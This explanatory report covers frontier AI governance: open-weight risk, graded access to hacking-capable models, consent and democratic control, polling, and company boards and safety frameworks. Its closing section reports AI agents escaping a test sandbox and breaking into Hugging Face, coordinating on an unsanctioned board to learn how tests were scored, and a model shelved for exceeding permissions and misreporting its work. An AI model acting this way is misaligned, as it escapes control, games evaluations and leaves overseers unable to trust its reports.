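### Compared with what?

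By 2023 Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models, and researchers disagreed about whether this could safely continue. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They accepted the benefits of openness but thought developers could achieve many of them in other ways, such as staged release, special access for research and audits, or wider public participation in decisions. They also doubted the comparison with open-source software, where volunteers find faults and fix them. Dangerous abilities in a model are harder to find and correct, and people who have downloaded the old version need not install a corrected one.

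Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied to this kind of argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked critics to show marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. For phishing emails, critics would first need to ask how many criminals can't already write one, and whether spam filters would stop the extra emails. They found that most of the earlier misuse studies they checked had skipped some of these steps. They provisionally concluded that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, but considerable risk in the production of fake intimate images.

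This test is sensible for a single release but works less well for a series, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, each looks harmless compared with the one before, but together they add five points. The test also favours developers who publish later. Once a reckless developer has published a model, a careful one can truthfully say that releasing something similar adds no risk, so the least cautious developer sets the standard for everyone.

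The reassuring finding about software flaws also dates from 2024. Two years later, AI models were finding serious flaws in every major operating system.

### How long withholding lasts

Keeping a model closed limits access to its capabilities only until someone publishes an equivalent. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Epoch combines many tests into one index and counts an open model as having caught up when its score is not clearly worse. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and developers of closed models don't always release their best models.

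In July 2026 AISI published a comparison of open and closed models that covers only hacking. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on simulated attacks on computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the long attacks, it matched closed models released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

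CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, similarly placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability near that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released about four months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in October on a separate index of cyber skills. These tests differ too much to show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, but they all put it at well under a year.

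Price matters as well as skill. A long simulated attack cost AISI's testers about $85 with a closed Claude model, $46 (by their estimate) with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Withholding a model helps most if people use those months well. By June 2026, Anthropic's partners had used its withheld model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that checking and repairing them had become the slow part. Repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could read security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks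 for about $1,000 each.

Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld, may stay ahead of open models for longer than usual. Epoch AI put it about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. At the usual lag of four to seven months, an open equivalent of this April 2026 model would arrive between August and November 2026. If open developers keep following the older trend, they would match it between March and June 2027. AISI warns that it can't tell from its results which is more likely. In either case, a developer over which Anthropic has no authority will decide whether to publish.

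### Access by degrees

Developers have options between releasing a model to everyone and keeping it to themselves, such as giving access only to selected organisations. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not offer the model to the general public. It gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

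In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic and, for most of them, might affect over 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those with access.

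OpenAI restricted some of GPT-6 Astra's abilities rather than the whole model. It released Astra widely in September 2026 with safeguards that refuse advanced hacking requests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of "alpha testers" got the full cyber functions at first, and vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Forlini reports that the testers included the US government and critical infrastructure companies, but that OpenAI declined to name them.

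Anthropic had already introduced a similar arrangement in June, with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work in fields such as hacking and biology, and vetted organisations get Mythos. The company can divide access this way only while it keeps the weights to itself.

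Graded access gives defenders a head start and lets a company learn from a small group before it widens access. It also makes the company a judge of who deserves protection. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among Anthropic's first partners, and all four had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. Including them made sense because billions of people depend on their software. But a rival company or a hospital in a poor country had nobody to appeal to. When a company keeps its list secret, as OpenAI did, outsiders can't check whether it chose well.

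The US government later contested some of Anthropic's choices. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and the public sector, might eventually take over the larger cybersecurity projects. In October it opened its *Cyber Verification Program* to applications at three levels of access. Security teams no longer had to wait for an invitation, though Anthropic still decides which of them to accept.

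## Consent: the claim of those who bear the risk

Anthropic chose which organisations got early protection from Claude Mythos Preview, and before that it chose to build the model. Most of the people whom such a model could harm had no part in either choice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, complained in 2025 that companies were pursuing potentially dangerous AI without "broad public consent". The argument behind that complaint has four steps:

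1. Building a sufficiently powerful AI system imposes a grave risk on everyone.
2. Anyone who imposes such a risk owes a justification to the people who bear it.
3. A developer's own belief that the risk is worth taking is not such a justification.
4. So the decision whether to build belongs to a wider body that can speak for those people.

The argument from consent assumes that the risk is serious, and some developers accept that it is. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Sceptics think this risk is tiny or imaginary, and if they are right, the argument fails. But a developer who agrees with the sceptics can't settle the question for everyone else, because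 the developer with the lowest estimate of the risk is the most likely to go ahead.

The risk also doesn't depend entirely on AI escaping human control. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, points out that an uncontrolled AGI threatens everybody, while one that obeys its owner threatens the owner's adversaries. The second threat is a good reason for other countries to want a say, but a weaker one for the owner's fellow citizens.

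### Risks that nobody agreed to

Drivers, airlines and chemical plants endanger strangers without their consent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that this can be acceptable. In his view, everyone has a claim not to be put at risk, but others may override it if the risk is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, because most people endangered by other people's cars also travel by road, legislatures set the speed limits, and an injured pedestrian can sue. Suing would not be possible after a large enough AI catastrophe, because there would be nobody left to sue or to compensate.

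Public authorities also limit the risks that businesses may impose. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public near a hazardous industry, such as a chemical plant. Over twenty years, that limit adds up to about 0.2%. If AI has more than a 0.2% chance of killing everyone within twenty years, its developers exceed that limit.

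If justification required everyone's agreement, however, nobody could do anything risky. Even if each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that all of them agreed would be about 0.03%.

Waiting needs a justification too. As Bostrom emphasises in arguing for speed, people who are now ill or old will die during a delay, and they haven't agreed to wait. A patient may accept a dangerous treatment for himself, but that gives him no right to accept it for his neighbours. A society that waits can also change its mind later, which it can't do after extinction. But the delay is just as final for someone who dies during it. A rule requiring everyone's consent would therefore forbid both building and waiting, so people need some other way to decide.

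### Why a developer's judgment isn't enough

The first three steps don't quite lead to the conclusion. An engineer can justify a bridge to the people who will cross it without giving them a vote. The argument also needs the premise that when informed people disagree about whether a justification is good enough, the party that gains from going ahead should not be the judge. Informed people clearly disagree about advanced AI, and its developers stand to gain a great deal.

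Some AI safety researchers reply that there may be no time for anyone else to judge. They would prefer the whole world to manage the arrival of AGI, but they don't expect it to, and they think committees would do the job badly. In their view, whoever is in a position to prevent a catastrophe will have to act, perhaps by using a safe AGI to stop others from building dangerous ones. They think this group should then leave the long-term future to a slower and broader process, without permanently fixing its own moral opinions or humanity's present ones, because future generations may learn to see our mistakes.

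The reply resembles the legal defence of necessity, which can excuse a stranger who breaks down a door to put out a fire. Courts are less sympathetic to someone who recklessly helped to start the fire. A developer that hurries towards AGI because others are has helped to create the emergency it cites. It would also have to judge for itself that its system was safe and that there was no time to consult anyone. Nobody could make it keep its promise to hand over the decisions afterwards.

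### Who counts as affected

The affected-interests principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin applies it to the question of who should be allowed to vote. A country can't settle that question by a vote, because it would first have to decide who could take part. Goodin thinks the principle offers the best answer, and that we usually let people in one territory vote together because living close together links their interests.

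The principle soon becomes very demanding. Who is affected depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who the voters are. Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible choice could affect, which gives almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. He recognises how impractical that is, and considers limiting what each country may do to outsiders, or making it compensate them. Compensation can't make up for extinction, but such limits could still help.

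A worldwide vote on whether to build superintelligence is less absurd than a worldwide vote on a local road, because extinction would affect everyone. It is harder to say who should vote on other decisions about AI. A company that lets its staff use a new model may affect fewer people, but the number grows if the model can break into other companies' computers.

About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, where several of the leading developers are based. Everyone else would share the danger but could not vote for the government that regulates those developers. Australia and New Zealand faced a similar problem in 1973, when they asked the International Court of Justice to stop French nuclear tests that were spreading radioactive fallout in the Pacific. The court ordered France to avoid causing fallout on their territory while it considered the case. France denied that the court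 had jurisdiction and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974, when it announced that it would move its tests underground. The court then dropped the case without ruling on whether the tests had been legal.

Future people can't vote or consent, although extinction would prevent them from existing. Someone could speak for them, as a Future Generations Commissioner has done in Wales since 2016, but would have to guess what they would want. People who would gain from AI, such as patients waiting for a cure, have an equally real interest. The principle gives them a say alongside those who fear the risk, but doesn't settle how much weight each group should have.

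### From consent to a vote

Actual consent, in which each person agrees individually, protects people best but is impossible at this scale. Using a chatbot doesn't count as consent to its successor, since people who boycott the chatbot face the same risk from the successor.

Hypothetical consent is what people would accept if they were well informed and reasoning fairly. It can include foreigners and future generations, and it doesn't let a single holdout block a decision. But someone has to work out what people would accept, and if the developer does this, it is still relying on its own judgment. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Hypothetical consent may help to show that a policy is fair, but it doesn't show that anyone authorised it.

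A majority vote produces a decision and gives each voter the same power, but it also allows 51% of voters to risk the lives of the other 49%. Requiring a larger majority to build would protect the minority better, for the same reason that a stricter voting rule suits a group that fears approving something by mistake. But it would also let a minority prolong a delay that most people think is causing deaths.

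Representation by a state is the only one of these methods backed by a working legal system. Legislators can study secret evidence, bargain over details and answer for the result at the next election. But they represent only their own citizens, and some governments don't hold free elections. Even where elections are free, people who choose a candidate for other reasons, such as taxes, express little about their views on superintelligence.

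In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) argue that guardrails are needed but not enough, and that democratic publics should also decide whether to pursue AGI at all. They write that "a few people at very few companies" now make that choice, and that no company board can represent everyone whose life AGI would change. They cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose not to develop.

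Lazar and Pascal consider it self-evident that leaving the choice to companies is undemocratic. I think this is less obvious than they suggest, because democracies have rarely asked for a public decision before someone invents something, even something as disruptive as the internet. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to views people have already formed. This approach works when people can see a harm in time to correct it. Lazar and Pascal have the better argument when a system might do permanent damage before voters can react.

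### Whether to build, and whose values

Whether anyone should build superintelligence and which values it should follow are separate decisions, though people often treat them as one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, want governments to decide first whether anyone should build it. *Aligned to whom?*, a page on the book's website, argues that a dispute over the right goal is premature because nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably pursue any chosen goal. It adds that the dispute may even be harmful, because it makes superintelligence look like a prize for whoever gets there first, and that people who disagree about religion and politics can still agree that they don't want to die.

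If someone did learn to control superintelligence, the two authors would favour coherent extrapolated volition, in which the system would look for what all living people would agree on if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be. This is a form of hypothetical consent, except that the machine would work out what people would accept. The two authors advise against including this proposal in any present agreement.

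Separating the decisions works well for anyone who shares their view of the danger. But for someone who thinks AI can be controlled, the decisions depend on each other. A person in Kenya might accept some risk for a system that served everyone, but none for a system that served only the United States or China, so she can't sensibly say whether it should be built until she knows whom it would serve.

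OpenAI and Anthropic have experimented with public input, but only on how a system should behave. In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for ways of letting the public help decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits set by law. The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic removed unsuitable statements, rewrote the popular ones to suit its training method, and trained a model on the result.

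About half the ideas in the public's list were also in Anthropic's. On tests covering nine kinds of social bias, the model trained on the public's list was less biased than one trained on Anthropic's, and the two were about equally good at language and mathematics. So the public's rules were workable. But nobody asked the participants whether Anthropic should build a more powerful model, and Anthropic was free to ignore the rules they proposed. As Lazar and Pascal put it, "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because whoever accepts the inputs has already decided which questions the public can weigh in on.

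A stronger version of public input would still leave this gap. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would study AI for three months and then choose three constitutions, the documents that set out a model's values. A developer would have to train its model on one of the three to win certain federal contracts. The council would have some authority over models' values, since few developers would want to lose the government's business, but it could not stop anyone from building a model.

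### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Superintelligence here means AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would remain until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

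By 26 July 2026 the letter had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. This range of signatories shows that the concern isn't confined to one party or profession, but the number of signatures shows little about the public as a whole because the letter counted only people who agreed with it.

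In March 2026 a coalition that included trade unions and religious groups repeated both conditions in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The coalition also wants independent overseers to review highly autonomous systems before development if it isn't obvious that people could control them, according to the text on *Say No To Reckless AI*, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' signature page for the declaration. The overseers would have the power to forbid a project, which amounts to a right of ratification.

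Under the October letter's two conditions, scientists would judge whether people can build superintelligence safely, the public would judge whether it wants the result, and neither could approve the project alone. The letter leaves open what share of scientists makes a consensus, which public has to agree, and who would announce that the conditions had been met. Developers could also try to build public support themselves. Mowshowitz reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, remembers hearing there that "we need to sell the public on AGI".

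One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, would have met these conditions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, interpreted them less strictly in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. He said the statement only demanded adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say might cause extinction, and wasn't a ban in the usual sense. His interpretation fits the first condition better than the second, since most people might still not want a safe system.

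Ball objected that only a global organisation with almost unchecked power could enforce such a prohibition. It would have to monitor every country's chips and research, and it might refuse ever to lift the ban, or might build superintelligence for itself. States that enforced the ban would have similar temptations. For example, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has left five recognised nuclear powers with their arsenals for more than half a century.

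Defending the letter against Ball, Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, said that people rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to enforce. Other defenders pointed out that governments already ban unsafe products without concentrating power. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, another page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the ban with nuclear arms treaties, which did not lead to totalitarianism. They argue that the ban need not be very intrusive today because frontier AI takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Enforcement would become much more intrusive if better chips and methods made such AI possible on a laptop.

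The danger Ball describes is serious, but it can also arise without a prohibition. A company or state that builds a superintelligence it can control would also have largely unchecked power, and would have gained it without asking anyone. The consent argument applies to both cases, so those who enforce a ban would also need authorisation from other people, and those people would need some way to remove them.

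### What people tell pollsters

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey that the institute released alongside the letter. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks down the survey's main result and mentions that the institute donates to Transformer's publisher. News organisations ran their own polls in autumn 2026, described in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

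| Pollster or sponsor | Sample | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | Should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 30% never; 34% only after confirmation that it can be safe and controlled |
| Associated Press and NORC | US adults, September 2026 | Is AI developing "too fast", "too slow" or "about right"? | 64% too fast; 8% too slow; 27% about right |
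| CBS News and YouGov | 2,051 US adults, 16–18 September 2026 | Should AI development stop, slow down or continue? | Slow down; very few say stop completely |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | US adults, published October 2026 | How great is the risk that AI leads to human extinction? | 33% say high |

In the survey, 30% of Americans rejected superintelligence outright, and another 34% would accept it if it were safe. Campaigners often add these first two figures in the table to say that 64% oppose superintelligence. But because the 34% would accept it if it were safe, the survey supports the letter's temporary prohibition much better than a permanent one. Only 5% supported the status quo, according to Mowshowitz.

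The sponsor campaigns for the policy that its respondents favoured, so the independent polls are important. They also show that Americans want more caution. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats said it was too fast, and that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. But respondents to the independent polls weren't asked about a prohibition on superintelligence, and someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may be worried about jobs rather than superintelligence.

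Support for caution in polls depends heavily on whether the question mentions what people would have to give up for it. Slightly fewer than half of the Associated Press's respondents said competing with China was highly important. In the CBS poll, most people said the United States must develop AI faster than China, but people also wanted to slow development down. A government could do both only if China slowed down too. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports the institute's February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, who chose between pairs of opposing statements. More than eight in ten favoured human oversight, which was an easy choice because they didn't have to give up anything for it.

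Opposition to superintelligence dates back to at least 2023 and extends beyond America. In September 2023, YouGov polled 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 60% of British adults favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans.

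Answering a poll is still not the same as making a decision. The respondent has perhaps a minute to think, hears no opposing case and doesn't have to choose among workable policies, and nobody has to act on the result. President Trump continued to oppose a slowdown in September 2026, when 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI.

But supporters of the consent argument need less from a poll than a legislator would. The argument puts the burden on whoever wants to impose the risk, so its supporters need to show only that people haven't agreed, and the polls are good evidence of that. Many respondents also expect superhuman AI to arrive despite their misgivings, as an analysis by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found, and half expect expert-level AI to come with minimal safeguards. Developers can't treat this resignation as permission, because people can expect something they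 would refuse if asked.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly gives people time to think. Organisers choose members at random so that they resemble the population, let them question experts, and ask them to agree on recommendations. In Ireland, 99 citizens discussed abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended a change to the constitution, but only parliament and the voters had the authority to make one. Parliament put a change to a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters approved it.

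Assemblies on AI have had narrower tasks. Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected citizens in early 2024 to advise on the European Union's approach to AI. California planned online discussions for June 2026 among a representative group of residents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026). The subject was how government should respond to AI's economic effects, such as whether to protect existing jobs or pay for retraining. These are useful questions for the public, but they presuppose that someone will build the technology.

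In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose a global assembly, independent of companies and governments, on the pace of AI development. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each would rather share the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will settle for a hare. Developers and governments might likewise all prefer a slower pace if they trusted one another to keep to it.

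For that they need someone to check what each developer is doing and a witness all sides believe. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators hired by the companies and using the companies' own risk thresholds could reassure a rival government. A randomly selected assembly would have no stake in any one company's success, and it would give foreigners a voice that national elections don't.

The stag hunt helps only if the developers would prefer a shared slowdown to winning. A company or government that valued a lead above everything else would still race, however much it trusted the others. Members of the assembly would also depend on experts to explain the technology, and many of the best-informed experts work for the developers. Even a well-informed assembly could stop a training run only with the help of a government that had the legal power to forbid it, or if the company had agreed beforehand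 to obey the assembly.

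## Company control: boards, trusts and release rules

Companies have made nearly all of these decisions themselves. One reason to leave the decisions with them is Jensen and Meckling's point that decisions go better when the person making them has the relevant knowledge. A developer's staff have run the tests, know how they trained the model and can read its logs.

Companies can also act faster than an outside agency probably could. On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training got online through a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a member of staff began to investigate three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI can now halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to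 *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家.

But speed matters mostly for stopping, and it is a good reason to let developers stop without permission. A launch or a larger training run can usually wait a few weeks, so speed is a poor reason to let developers go ahead with either one without permission.

The case against company control is that developers profit from going ahead and nobody outside the company gave them the authority to endanger other people. In KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute welcomed OpenAI's September 2026 decision to hold back a model but said that government-approved regulators should check safety too. David Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, thinks companies should manage any safety risks themselves, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety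 concerns*.

The leading companies have tried to answer the objection about profit with boards, trusts and safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, finds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these frameworks share several features, including conditions for halting development and some form of oversight. How much such rules restrain a company depends on who applies them and who can change them.

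### OpenAI's board and November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's board had unusually strong formal authority. It governed the non-profit that controlled the business, owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public little further explanation.

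Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and only one of the four, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

The directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman. But the employees could leave, and Microsoft was ready to hire them, so the board could not have kept to its decision without losing most of the company's staff. The employees also had a financial stake in the outcome, since many expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

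The board also had trouble finding out what the company was doing. Helen Toner, another of the four, said in 2024 that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. According to Keach Hagey's biography *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told the board that a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one.

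A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is still a warning to any board whose main power is to dismiss the chief executive, because that power is so disruptive that directors can't easily use it over a single launch.

### Who can halt a release at OpenAI

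OpenAI later gave a committee a narrower power, the authority to delay launches. It set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the board, with Altman as a member, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. The committee gained the authority to delay launches that September, when OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*.

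In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, allowed the change on conditions. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee may halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

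This is a real right of ratification, and two states could take OpenAI to court for ignoring it. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings only as an observer, which gives him more independence. When the Associated Press asked him in November 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped a release, he declined to say.

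OpenAI makes most decisions at a lower level, under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers models that could help cause severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two danger levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development as well.

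OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members and chair are appointed by the company's leadership, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. He can decide without the group, so it cannot hold up a decision. The board's committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The chief executive who runs the research and the products also approves their release, a combination Fama and Jensen warned against. A director is the first person who could refuse a release without being his subordinate. But she would have to learn of the problem in time, mostly from the people whose decision she was reviewing.

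OpenAI also allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, must announce the change, and must stay more careful than the rival. These limits are sensible, but they would still let safeguards weaken somewhat in a race.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it created a Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep investors from having final control. The trust's members may not hold shares in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors. Under a plan Anthropic announced in 2023, they gained the power, in stages, to elect a majority of the company's directors.

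The trust has the same weakness as OpenAI's old board, since it acts on a particular model only through the directors it elects. A second weakness, particular to the trust, is that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change its powers without its consent. Anthropic included this provision in case the arrangement failed, but it makes the trust's independence depend partly on who owns the shares. KBC reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and planned to warn investors that AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

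Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and shared the decision with the board and the trust. In 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who also led its scientific work. Having two people decide is better than having one, but Kaplan had a large stake in the research. The 2026 version dropped the promise to pause. It relies on published Risk Reports and still leaves the decision with the company.

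Even in 2025 the board could amend the policy without the trust's agreement, provided it consulted the trust first. The policy had already changed in ways outsiders could easily miss. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of precautions, ASL-4, by the time it had a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, although it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests that the promise covered. Anthropic told Obsolete, for the article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for the fourth level.

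### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 after promising it an ethics board. DeepMind's leaders later spent years asking for more legal independence, but the talks ended in 2021 without Google granting it. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, plans for handling dangerous capabilities now go to internal councils for approval. The directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, are above those councils. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a little over half the shareholder votes.

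Meta's framework leaves release decisions to senior executives, who consider advice from researchers inside and outside the company. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes, so the other shareholders can't overrule him.

| Company | Proposes | Ratifies | Monitors inside the company | Can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research and product teams | Chief executive or his delegate | Safety staff, Safety Advisory Group | Board; its safety committee can halt a release |
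| Anthropic | Research and product teams | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 rules) | Safety staff | Board, a majority of which the trust can elect |
| Google DeepMind | Research and product teams | Internal councils | Safety staff, AGI Safety Council | Alphabet's board, and through it the founders |
| Meta | Research and product teams | Senior executives | Internal reviewers | Zuckerberg |

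### The decisions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly sealed environment where the company was testing how well they could attack software, and broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model, which played a key role. OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model.

METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI had weaker safeguards in its own laboratory than on its public products. This is a strong argument for having someone approve internal tests as well as launches.

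Several stops and one major release followed.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Decider named | Grounds given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks in summer | Pause some training, including some of GPT-6 Astra's | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Until 28 August | Hold back a large run for later versions of Astra | OpenAI | New security requirements had to be in place first |
| Several weeks, disclosed 31 August | Pause riskier training environments and outside hacking tests | Anthropic | Followed its own models' break-ins during tests |
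| 1 September | Classify Astra as Critical for hacking | OpenAI | Benchmarks and expert tests |
| 3 September | Release Astra | OpenAI | Tests of its refusals and behaviour, plus monitoring |
| 11 days from late September | Halt training and evaluation of the most capable models | OpenAI | A model in training had reached the internet |
| 28 September | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | It exceeded its permissions too often and reported its work poorly |

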